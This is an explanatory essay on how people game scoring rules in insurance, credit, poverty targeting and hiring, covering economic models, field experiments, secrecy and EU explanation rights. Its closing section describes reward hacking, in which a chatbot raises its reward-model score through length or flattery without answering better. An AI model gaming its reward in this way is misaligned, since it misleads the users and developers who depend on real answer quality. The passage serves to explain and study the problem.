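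Reducing the discount works less well when gaming is cheap. If switching cost only 60 a year, the gap would have to fall below 60, and the insurer would lose more than half of the accuracy that fuel provides. The smaller discount also does nothing for the 450 weak roofs.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a general argument for using such data less than accuracy seems to require. In their model, each person has a natural value η of some feature, which is what the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The decision-maker sees only the feature x that the person presents, and makes the decision

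Y = βx + β₀

The weight β is the reward for a higher x, so people respond to it by presenting

x = η + mβγ

where m is how easy the feature is for everyone to change. A high x can therefore mean a high natural value or a talent for gaming. If everybody had the same γ, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every x and lose nothing. The harm comes from differences in gaming ability, which a larger weight magnifies.

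Frankel and Kartik divide the average squared error into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the decision-maker made the best linear use of x. Misallocation loss is the extra error from failing to do so. In their worked example, m is 1, η and γ each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. If the constant β₀ corrects for the average amount of gaming, their formula for the total error becomes (1 − β)² + β⁴, which gives these results:

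| How the decision-maker sets the weight | Weight β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses data from before anyone gamed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Retrains until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the settled weight of 0.68, the decision-maker is making the best use of the data, so misallocation loss is zero. A small cut in the weight barely raises this loss, because it is at its minimum. The same cut discourages gaming, which reduces information loss by more. The best weight is therefore below the settled one, as Frankel and Kartik prove for any correlation between η and γ short of a perfect one.

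The decision-maker has to commit to the lower weight because the resulting data make it look like a mistake. At a weight of 0.59, people game the feature less, so it becomes more informative, and a new regression would give a weight of 0.74. Adopting that weight would bring the gaming back. Similarly, in Disasterland, a year of claims at premiums of 655 and 465, a gap of 190, would show that gas homes still lose 240 more than electric ones.

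The recommended reduction is modest. If gaming ability is unrelated to the natural value, the best weight is never less than about 79% of the settled one. The model counts only accuracy, not what people spend on gaming, so an insurer or regulator who cared about wasted stoves would have another reason to reduce the weight. But the conclusion can reverse if the decision-maker values gaming ability itself. For example, a score that reflects preparation is useful to a college that wants students who are good at preparing for tests.

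Competition makes the commitment hard to keep. A rival could offer electric homes a premium of 450, less than 465 but more than their expected loss of 440. The original insurer would be left with gas homes that pay 655 and cost 680. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks that use credit data, and suggest that their result may be an argument for government intervention in such markets.

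Another way to commit is to let someone else compute the score. Frankel and Kartik describe a model from Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* in which people can game several features to different degrees. An intermediary combines the features into one score, and the decision-maker then makes the best use of that score. If the decision-maker sees only the score, it can change how strongly it responds to the total, but it can't restore the weight the intermediary took away from an easily gamed feature. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker that could commit to a rule would respond less to every feature than one that retrained until its rule settled.

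### Measuring manipulation costs in Kenya

To reduce the right weights, a decision-maker needs to know how easily people can change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which lenders use data from an applicant's phone to decide how much to lend. They cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who gamed one such lender by using 30 SIM cards to work out its formula, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

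Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 indicators of how they used their phones, such as calls, texts, battery level and movement. Each week, the app offered them a "challenge" with a payment in Kenyan shillings, each worth about one US cent. The challenges were of three kinds:

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment however they used their phones, which showed their natural behaviour.
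- In simple challenges, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250. Some challenges deducted money instead.
- In complex challenges, the app paid them according to a prediction. One offered up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

The researchers used the simple challenges to estimate manipulation costs. They assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², so each additional unit costs more than the last. Someone who gets β for each unit will go on until another unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at

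d = β / c

The size of the response therefore gives c. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would lead to roughly 29 more texts a week. For calls made, c was 0.48, so one cent per call would lead to about two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated behaviours, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. Responses were roughly proportional to the rewards, as the formula implies, although people responded less to deductions.

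Gaming ability also varied between people. Those who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9% easier to change their behaviour. When differences that the survey questions did not capture are included, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

Ordinary regression assumes that behaviour will stay the same. For a single behaviour x and a target y, such as income, it chooses α and β to minimise the average of

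(y − α − βx)²

The adjusted method replaces x with what people will do once they face the rule, and minimises the average of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

with c varying from person to person. Since β now appears inside the behaviour as well, the method takes into account that a larger weight will cause more gaming.

Björkegren and colleagues compared it with LASSO, a common type of regression that shrinks the weights and drops the least useful features. They limited both methods to three behaviours so that participants could read the rules on a small screen. For income, the two methods gave these weights, in cents per call or text:

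| Behaviour | Manipulation cost c | Weight from LASSO | Weight from the adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjusted method put almost three quarters less weight on the number of texts sent, but only about an eighth less on calls. It also dropped the number of texts received and instead used the number of evening texts, which was somewhat harder to change.

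The researchers then assigned participants at random to one rule or the other and either showed them the formula or kept it hidden. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in dollars, between what each person received and what the researchers would have paid based on the person's actual characteristic.

| Situation | Income, LASSO | Income, adjusted | All targets, LASSO | All targets, adjusted |
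|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | 3.57 | 3.58 | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | 3.68 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjusted rules gave up a little accuracy when nobody had a reason to game. When participants could see the formula, the adjusted rules reduced the error by 11% across all targets (p = 0.021). Revealing the formula raised LASSO's error by 23%, but switching to the adjusted rules at the same time limited the rise to about 9%. For income alone, the 5% improvement could easily have been chance (p = 0.495), partly because each rule had fewer than 100 weekly observations.

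This is the best field evidence so far that a decision-maker can anticipate gaming and adjust for it, because the researchers tested their rules on people who were responding to them. The evidence is less convincing for targets such as poverty. The pooled result includes targets that were measures of phone use, such as how many texts a participant had sent in an earlier week, and a rule for predicting texts will rely on behaviour that is easy to game. The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

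The model of behaviour was only partly accurate. It overestimated the damage gaming would do to LASSO with the formula shown, predicting an error of 7.78 when the actual error was 4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted rules was close, at 4.02 compared with an actual 4.13. The estimated costs of changing behaviours that hardly responded to rewards run into the millions, but the method deliberately pushes estimates toward high costs to reduce noise, so these figures show little more than that the behaviours are hard to change.

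A cheaper approach is to ask people how much they think others would game. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and staff of the research centre, and their answers had a 0.30 correlation with the measured costs. In simulations that Björkegren and colleagues (2026) report in an updated appendix, rules based on these guesses improved predictions of income about four fifths as much as rules based on measured costs, but did not improve predictions of intelligence. An insurer could get better estimates by offering different stove discounts in randomly chosen districts and counting how many owners switched.

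### Rules under which nobody gains by cheating

The adjusted rules in Kenya allowed some gaming and corrected for it. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, look for rules that give people no reason to game. They study prizes that an authority awards by score, such as school places or public housing. They define "falsification" as any costly and socially wasteful way of changing one's score, which would include buying a stove to get the discount.

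Write α(s) for the chance that someone who presents a score of s gets the prize, and c(t|s) for the cost of presenting t when the true score is s, as a fraction of the prize's value. Nobody gains by falsifying if, for every pair of scores,

α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s)

The benefit of a better score must never exceed the cost of faking it. The narrower stove discount follows this principle because it offers 190 for something that costs 200.

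A rule with a strict cutoff is usually easy to game. Suppose a government scores applicants' need for roof repairs from 0 to 20 and wants to give grants to those whose true score is at least 10, so it sets the cutoff there. Each false point costs an applicant a tenth of the grant's value. An applicant with a true score of 6 can then get the whole grant by spending 40% of its value on four false points. Everyone with a true score between 0 and 10 can gain in this way, so the score no longer separates them from the people the government wants to help.

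A rule removes the incentive to lie only if the chance of a grant rises by no more than 10 percentage points for each point of score. Under the best such rule, the chance rises steadily from zero at a score of 5 to 100% at 15. An applicant who scores 8 has a 30% chance, and one who scores 12 has 70%. Nobody gains by lying, but one in eight deserving applicants gets nothing, and an equal number of undeserving applicants get grants.

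The government could avoid those mistakes by setting the cutoff at 20. Applicants with true scores above 10 would then find it worthwhile to fake the missing points, while those below 10 would not. All the grants would go to the right people, but the deserving applicants would spend, on average, half the value of their grants on faking. An earlier paper, *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez‐Richet and Skreta, 2022), shows that the most accurate tests rely on this kind of "productive falsification". Such tests set a stricter standard than the one the authority cares about. They also give undeserving applicants some chance of approval, which reduces their incentive to cheat. This is unnecessary in the grant example because faking a score of 20 would cost undeserving applicants more than the grant is worth.

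Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) call the accuracy lost by ruling out falsification the "price of honesty." In the example, if the value of helping someone rises evenly with the score and is zero at 10, the honest rule achieves about 92% of the value that the cutoff of 20 does. But the average applicant's benefit, net of the cost of faking, doubles from a quarter of a grant to half a grant, and no applicant is worse off. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that applicants generally prefer the honest rule when faking has increasing returns to scale, as with emissions-cheating software, which is easy to reuse once someone has written it.

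A rule that gives applicants no reason to falsify their scores is worth the loss of accuracy when the authority gives enough weight to applicants' welfare or to the harm that falsification does to others. In Germany, for example, organ donations fell by 20% to 40% after a scandal over manipulated liver transplant lists. Such a rule is also more attractive when faking is hard, since the rule can then be steeper and more accurate, and when the score is only weakly related to who deserves the prize.

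Designing a rule of this kind requires knowing how much money or effort faking takes, and the rule works badly if some people can fake with almost none. In Colombia, where officials could alter thousands of poverty scores at a keyboard, a rule that removed every incentive to cheat would have had to make the score nearly irrelevant. It may also be hard to tell a family that it deserved help but lost a lottery. If a benefit can be divided, a sliding scale of payments could give similar incentives without leaving the result to chance.

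### Audits and penalties

Instead of making the reward smaller, a decision-maker can make gaming more expensive. Suppose some gas owners simply tell the insurer that they cook with electricity, which saves them 240 a year and costs nothing. The insurer visits a share p of the homes that claim to have electric stoves. Anyone it catches has to pay the gas premium and a fine F. Lying stops being worthwhile when

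p × F > (1 − p) × 240

With a fine of 960, the insurer has to visit just over one home in five, or about 100 of the 500 homes that really are electric. With a fine of 9,600, it would need to visit only about 12.

Large fines seem to save money, but they can do more harm when inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of the honest households they visit, honest households would pay a total of about 1,920 a year under the smaller fine and about 2,340 under the larger one. The larger fine would hit only about one honest household every four years, but could ruin it. In an aid programme, most of the people who might be fined could not pay, and withdrawing their aid by mistake would do the harm that the programme exists to prevent.

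*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audits to the formal model of gaming. People in its model can either improve or fake their features, and the risk of detection makes faking less attractive without affecting improvement. Audits can therefore make honest improvement the better way to qualify, even if the rule stays the same. The paper's welfare analysis weighs this benefit against the cost of the audits and the harm to honest people who are wrongly flagged.

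How payments are calculated affects how many audits are needed. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed sum among people who may exaggerate their claims. Suppose two households have each lost 50 in a storm and share a relief fund of 100. If the fund pays in proportion to claims, a household that claims 100 while the other claims 50 gets about 67 instead of 50. If the fund gives everyone the same amount, up to what each person claims, the household gains nothing by exaggerating. The paper proves that this equal division needs the fewest audits when claims can be only high or low and audits are always accurate. However, a household that really did lose 100 would also get only 50.

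But none of these audits would stop the Disasterland investor, who really does install electric stoves, so the insurer has to look at roofs. Audits of Medicare diagnoses have the same limit, because they can catch false diagnoses but not the overpayment that comes from recording true ones more completely.

The insurer could save money by inspecting homes at random. Suppose it charges everyone 200, inspects one home in five each year, and adds 4,000 to the bill of anyone found to have a weak roof. A weak roof would still cost its owner an extra 800 a year on average, so strengthening it for 500 would still save the owner money, and the insurer would need only a fifth as many inspections. But an owner who couldn't afford the repairs would face a one-in-five chance of an extra 4,000 charge every year, which is the kind of risk people buy insurance to avoid.

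### Dropping the feature

Removing cooking fuel from the pricing rule is simple, and it ends the discount for electric stoves as long as no other feature, such as electricity use, restores it. The insurer would then charge everyone 560. It would lose the feature's whole 14,400 reduction in squared error, whereas narrowing the gap would lose only 625 of it. Electric homes would pay 120 more than their expected losses, so rivals that still used cooking fuel could easily attract them. A legal ban on the feature would prevent this because it would bind every insurer.

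Björkegren and colleagues object that dropping features treats each one as either impossible or effortless to change, when most are in between. In their phone data, average battery level was one of the better predictors and also easy to manipulate. Their simulations showed that excluding the most manipulable behaviours made rules harder to game, but sometimes made the predictions worse overall. In extreme cases, none of the remaining behaviours was predictive enough for LASSO to use.

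Leaving the choice of features to LASSO doesn't help either. In another of their simulations, one behaviour predicted the target better than a second but was much easier to game. As the researchers increased the penalty, LASSO dropped the harder-to-game behaviour first, because it selects features only by how well they predicted the target before anyone responded to the rule.

Dropping a feature makes more sense when it is very easy to game. The best weight is then close to zero anyway, and the decision-maker doesn't have to estimate it. It may also be right to drop a feature that is unfair to use, however hard it is to game. But dropping a proxy does not by itself reward improvement.

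### Retraining more often

Many firms keep their rules secret and retrain them regularly so that the weights follow changes in behaviour. Firms would need to retrain even if nobody gamed the rules, because proxies become less predictive over time. But each retrained rule is fitted to behaviour under the previous one, so the weights may cycle or settle at values that still lead people to waste money on gaming.

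Björkegren and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with three behaviours, choosing manipulation costs that would make gaming very damaging. The first rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data, but 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error in use to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215. After 1,000 rounds, the error was still alternating between large and even larger values. The adjusted method, which had accurate information about the distribution of manipulation costs, had an error of about 7. Every retrained rule seemed to predict well on its training data, so a developer would not have seen the problem there.

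The results were less dramatic in simulations based on the Kenyan data. After about four rounds, retraining did nearly as well as the adjusted method. Further rounds made the rule slightly worse for income, and for intelligence they left it less accurate than it had been before any retraining.

Frequent retraining can also restore weight that was deliberately taken off a proxy. In Disasterland, an automatic update would restore the gap of 240, and owners would start buying stoves again. The insurer can still use new data to check whether the link between stoves and roofs has changed, but someone has to keep the gap below what a stove costs.

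## Should people be told how they are scored?

Keeping a rule secret is the easiest way to discourage gaming, because people don't know what to change to improve their scores. The investor in Disasterland began replacing stoves only after noticing the discount. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* mentions that Fair Isaac, which produces credit scores, keeps its exact formula secret to make it harder to game, and that Google keeps changing its secret search-ranking algorithm for a similar reason. The Kenyan phone experiment also provides some field evidence for secrecy, since the ordinary rule became less accurate once participants could see the formula.

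But secrecy also hides a rule's mistakes. GFDRR imagines a country, Disasterland, whose government uses a machine-learning model to choose which flood-prone homes to buy out. Some owners who don't want to leave see that neighbours in seemingly similar situations can stay. The government can't explain the difference, so the owners have nothing specific to challenge. An owner who doesn't know that the model uses a certain record can't point out that the record is wrong.

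Secrecy is also weak protection against insiders, such as the Colombian officials who could alter thousands of answers at a keyboard. People who don't know the rule will guess. Indonesian families hid their televisions, although the formula ignored them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) reports that volunteers in Germany collected people's credit records to try to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company.

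### What a wrong guess costs the decision-maker

Ghalme and colleagues ask how accurate a rule remains when people have to work it out from the cases they have seen. Write f for the real rule and f̂ for people's estimate of it. The "price of opacity" is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the share of people the decision-maker misjudges when they respond to their estimate, and the second is the share it misjudges when they know the real rule. If the price is positive, the decision-maker would do better to publish.

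A small error in the estimate can have a large effect. Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score, and only those with a true score of at least 50 will repay. Anyone can inflate their score by up to 20 points, and will do so to get a loan. If the lender publishes its rule, it can set the pass mark at 70. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 70 then inflates their score to 70, and nobody below 50 can reach the mark, so the lender makes no mistakes.

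If the lender hides the pass mark and applicants guess that it is 68, those who need to will inflate their scores to exactly 68 and be turned down. The lender then wrongly rejects everyone with a true score between 50 and 70, a fifth of all applicants, although the guess was off by only two points. If applicants guess 72 instead, only those with true scores between 50 and 52 give up, and the lender misjudges just 2% of applicants.

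Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy increases a rule's error (a positive "price of opacity") whenever the share of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Each changed result either adds a mistake or corrects one, and secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule made. In the lender's case the published rule made none, so every changed result was a new mistake.

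They also simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. They used six features that borrowers could change, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few other cases, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Applicants with few connections on the site had less to learn from. One user in the simulation would have got a loan without changing anything, but had mostly seen refusals, so made a change and was turned down because of it.

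The result depends heavily on what the lender assumes. Ghalme and colleagues model a lender that raises its pass mark as if everyone knew the rule, then keeps the rule secret. In the example above, a secret mark of 50 would have worked perfectly if nobody had tried to game it. Ghalme and colleagues also show that a lender that could predict people's guesses could plan for them. In one of their simulated populations, hiding the rule consistently made it more accurate. The loan data are also less realistic than they look, because the researchers simulated the borrowers' responses and counted an error when the rule disagreed with Prosper's own risk grade, not when a borrower failed to repay.

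Applicants may rely on earlier rules instead of other people's results, as students do when universities publish last year's cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it. They prove that secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one. These are worst cases, and they assume that some fixed rule would have judged everybody correctly and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise.

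### When publishing the rule leads to improvement

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* gives a different reason to publish the scoring rule. In its model, a firm wants to hire talented applicants but can't see talent. It can see a causal feature, education, which makes anyone more productive and is easier for talented people to acquire. It also uses a feature that is merely correlated with talent and takes almost no effort to change, such as wearing glasses. If the firm keeps its rule secret, applicants know that education matters but don't know that glasses do. If it publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses, so glasses no longer help predict talent and applicants can stand out only through education.

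Here is an example with invented numbers that fit the model. Half of the applicants are talented. Eighty percent of talented applicants and 20% of untalented ones wear glasses. The job pays 100. A talented employee produces 150 and an untalented one produces nothing. A degree adds 40 to the output of either, and getting one costs a talented applicant 50 and an untalented one 120.

| | Rule hidden | Rule published |
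|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a degree | None | All the talented ones |
| Applicants the firm hires | Those with glasses, 80% of them talented | Those with a degree, all of them talented |
| Firm's profit per applicant | 10 | 45 |
| Average gain of a talented applicant | 80 | 50 |
| Average gain of an untalented applicant | 20 | 0 |

While the rule is hidden, talented applicants already have an 80% chance of a job, so a degree isn't worth 50 to them. Publishing the rule removes the advantage of their glasses and makes the degree worthwhile. The firm gains a lot, and both groups of applicants lose. The paper finds that in most cases where the firm prefers to publish the rule, applicants would prefer that it didn't.

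Publishing can raise the firm's profit even if it no longer separates the two groups. If a degree cost untalented applicants 90 instead of 120, they would get one too, and the firm would hire everyone for a profit of 15 per applicant. That is more than the 10 it makes under secrecy, because the degrees make all its employees more productive. But if a degree cost talented applicants 110, nobody would get one, and the firm would have no way to tell people apart once the glasses stopped working. It would then hire nobody and earn nothing.

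The two arguments for openness rest on nearly opposite assumptions about secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues assume that people try to game a hidden rule and do it badly. The hiring model assumes that people don't try to guess the hidden feature, so secrecy fully protects the proxy, but the firm may still be better off revealing it. This second argument requires a causal feature that the firm can observe. The Disasterland insurer has none, so publishing its stove discount would lead people to buy stoves without improving their roofs.

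A decision-maker can also publish part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that announces its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are weak in one subject must prepare for both or take a chance. In the formal model, the firm names a set of possible rules that includes the real one, and people make a change only if it would satisfy every rule in the set. The best set generally contains the real rule and some, but not all, of the other possible rules. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) also finds cases where partial disclosure is best, in a model where people hold beliefs about which rule is likely.

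This power is easy to abuse. A firm with no restrictions could name its real rule and its opposite, and no change would ever seem worthwhile to applicants. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that limits how vague the firm can be. For a given rule, naming a larger set of possible rules can only make it harder for qualified people to make sure they pass. The model also assumes that applicants are extremely cautious, but real applicants may well gamble on the more likely rule, as students do when they guess what will be in an exam.

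### Secret poverty scores in Colombia and Jordan

After scores under the first Sisbén formula bunched just below the cutoff for aid, Colombia withheld later formulas to make manipulation harder. The current version, Sisbén IV, sorts households into four groups, from A (extreme poverty) to D (not poor), by their estimated capacity to earn income. Fundación Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital-rights organisation, notes that the classification algorithm is confidential and that the national planning department alone designs, runs and controls the system. This appears to conflict with a decree, published by Función Pública, the civil-service department, requiring Sisbén to follow principles of transparency and publicity of information.

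Keeping the weights secret probably makes it harder for families to aim for a score just under a cutoff, though they can still guess which answers make them look poor. It also leaves people to work out the scoring from each other. Fundación Karisma's *El SISBÉN IV, ciudadanía y redes sociales* (2022) describes confusion on social media about the new score, and the tactics people used to learn about it.

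The harm from secrecy is clearest for families who miss out on aid. Rodríguez Rincón (2026) reported in *Sisbén* on 3 December that Amnesty International had examined why two programmes, Colombia Mayor and Renta Ciudadana, fail to reach many people who could receive aid, and what part the Sisbén algorithm plays. A poor family might be left out because of a wrong answer, an outdated interview, a small budget or a badly chosen weight. Without the formula, neither the family nor an outside researcher can easily tell which.

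Colombia is replacing Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry, which is meant to classify people by their actual incomes. *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026) reported that the registry will do this by comparing records from 47 public bodies, and that the change began in Bogotá on 1 July. About a week later, *Atención beneficiarios del Sisbén* (Pulzo, 2026) gave a new starting date of 1 August. The transition was still under way in October, according to *Sisbén* (Ojeda, 2026).

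Comparing official records should make it harder to qualify by giving interviewers false answers. But it gives people a reason to keep their income out of the records, and Pritadrajati points out that someone who sells food from home or helps in a family business may already barely appear in government data. The new system may not be any more open. Fundación Karisma's *Comentarios al proyecto de decreto sobre el RUI* (2024) objected that the draft decree gave neither the planning department nor the bodies supplying data any explicit duty to ensure transparency or allow public oversight.

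Jordan's Takaful programme uses a formula with 57 indicators and undisclosed weights to rank families that apply for cash. In *Automated Neglect*, Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the choice of indicators, which include household water and electricity use. These aren't reliable signs of wealth, since a poor family with an old refrigerator may use more electricity than a richer one with a new model. Some applicants also believed they had lost out because they owned an old car that they needed to get to work.

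The World Bank has long defended this kind of targeting as a way to get more of a limited budget to the poorest people. That is a reason to rank families, but not in itself a reason to hide how they are ranked. Applicants have to report their electricity use, so they already know it matters. Hiding its weight mainly keeps them from learning whether it caused a refusal and whether going without lights to look poorer would be worth it.

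### Advice that recommends a new stove

A decision-maker can keep the full formula secret and still tell people who were turned down what they could change. Researchers call such advice recourse. The most common kind is a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest or easiest change to a person's features that would flip the decision. For a gas home in Disasterland, the advice would be to switch to electricity, which would lower the premium but not the risk.

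König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, compare three ways to choose the advice:

- A counterfactual explanation looks for the cheapest set of new feature values that the model would accept.
- Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action that leads to acceptance, and takes into account that changing one feature may change others.
- Improvement-focused recourse looks for the cheapest action that is likely to change the target itself.

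In symbols, improvement-focused recourse picks the cheapest action a for which

P(Y = 1 after a, for a person with features x) ≥ γ

where Y = 1 means that the person really is qualified, and γ is the confidence the adviser wants. König and colleagues use the example of a hospital that admits visitors only if a model rates their risk of Covid as low. The usual methods may suggest cough drops, which hide a symptom. Improvement-focused advice would suggest a vaccination.

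The methods were tested in simulations with four datasets. In one, the task was to predict programming skill from its causes, such as a degree, and from signs of it, such as activity on the code-sharing website GitHub. Both ordinary methods recommended that every applicant polish their GitHub profile. Wherever gaming was possible and easy, hardly anyone who followed such advice became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which worked but required more effort.

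People who improve also need the model to notice. König and colleagues prove that if the model still predicts accurately after people have acted, and accepts anyone whose predicted chance of being qualified is above t, then people who follow the advice have at least a

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

chance of acceptance. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%. In Disasterland the condition fails, because the model has no data on roofs. An owner who followed the good advice would pay for a stronger roof and get no discount.

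Ordinary advice can also backfire when many people follow it. If enough gas owners take the tip about stoves, the insurer's next price change can leave them worse off than if they had ignored it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in general. In a simulation based on college admissions, retraining the model cut the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary advice by nearly 80%, while improvement-focused advice kept working. The researchers deliberately made gaming easier than improvement, so the 80% figure doesn't show how often this happens.

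Even advice to change a real cause can fail after retraining. In one example, a firm accepts applicants who are more likely than not to be qualified. At first, 55% of people with a degree are qualified. Rejected applicants then follow the advice to get a degree, but only about 18% of them become qualified, because most lack independence, which also matters and which the firm can't see. Once these applicants make up a fifth of the data, the share of qualified people among degree holders falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects all degree holders. The advice was right about the effect of a degree but failed because the people who received it were an unusual group.

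Improvement-focused advice requires much more knowledge than a prediction does. Tailoring it to one person requires a full causal model, with an equation for how each variable arises from its causes. Advice based on average effects for groups of similar people requires only a diagram of what causes what, but it assumes that no confounder is missing from the data. That assumption fails in Disasterland, because the insurer doesn't know how wealthy its customers are. The insurer can still be confident that strong roofs prevent damage, because engineers have established this in other ways. The causes of targets such as poverty or creditworthiness are far less certain, so an agency that told families how to become less poor would often be guessing.

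### Interactive tools and appeals

GFDRR suggests that people affected by a model should be able to change its inputs and see how the results differ. This makes nonsense easy to spot and can build trust, but GFDRR warns that it can also make a system more vulnerable to misuse. In Disasterland, an owner would need only two tries, one with gas and one with electricity, to find the discount that the investor discovered over years of renovations. A safer tool would show customers how the insurer calculated their own premium and let them correct their data, without allowing unlimited experiments.

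GFDRR also recommends a formal way to appeal, with human review and as much technical information about the decision as possible. It adds that an appeal may not be enough, because sometimes nobody can determine whether a decision was correct. That would be a serious problem for a forecast of a rare flood, whereas an assessment of a roof is easier to check because an inspector can look at the roof.

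Appeals about the roof could get rid of the stove discount. Suppose any owner can get a free, accurate inspection, and those with strong roofs then pay 200. All 550 owners with strong roofs would ask for one. The insurer would know that the remaining 450 roofs are weak and would charge 1,000 for each, whatever the owner cooks with. Those owners could save 800 a year by strengthening their roofs, but nothing by buying a new stove. The insurer would get the benefits of measuring roofs without inspecting all 1,000 homes at the start. If owners had to pay for the inspection, though, some with strong roofs wouldn't appeal, and the poorest would be the most likely to keep overpaying.

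### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, so GFDRR overstated the rule when it wrote in 2021 that EU law forbids such decisions. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. People can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rights belong to individuals, so the Disasterland investment firm would not have them.

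The EU's Court of Justice has strengthened these rights. In a case about SCHUFA in December 2023, it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

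The court also suggested that a company could explain a decision by telling people how far different data would have changed the result. In Disasterland, such a counterfactual explanation might be "You would pay 240 less with an electric stove." König and colleagues distinguish between contesting a decision and improving one's situation. This explanation gives a customer what they need to object that cooking fuel is a poor reason for a high premium, even though it is bad advice about protecting against storms.

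The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that seriously affect people and rely on certain systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, rate creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. They don't include systems that price home insurance, so the right wouldn't extend to the Disasterland premium.

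An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits, credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Since the right to an explanation depends on a system being classed as high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, someone in the EU who wants to know why a model turned down their application has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

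## Does the same thing happen when the score judges an AI system?

Developers who want a chatbot to give good answers have a problem much like the insurer's, because they can't directly measure the quality of millions of answers. They therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score higher on it. If people usually preferred long or flattering answers in the training data, the reward model may score answers higher for length and flattery, and the chatbot can then raise its score without answering any better.

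### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Raters see a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of answers A and B into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

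Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe how length could become a proxy for quality. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better:

answer length ← informativeness → quality

Suppose the longer of two answers wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model whose only input was length would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85 points. Padding an answer with repetition would also earn those points, although no reader would like the answer more.

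Real reward models take the whole answer as input, so they are more like an insurer that has data on roofs. But facts are much harder to check than length, and a model can keep giving weight to an easy feature when the important one is hard to judge. The same can happen with formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to stop reward models from exploiting five style features, including length and paragraph breaks.

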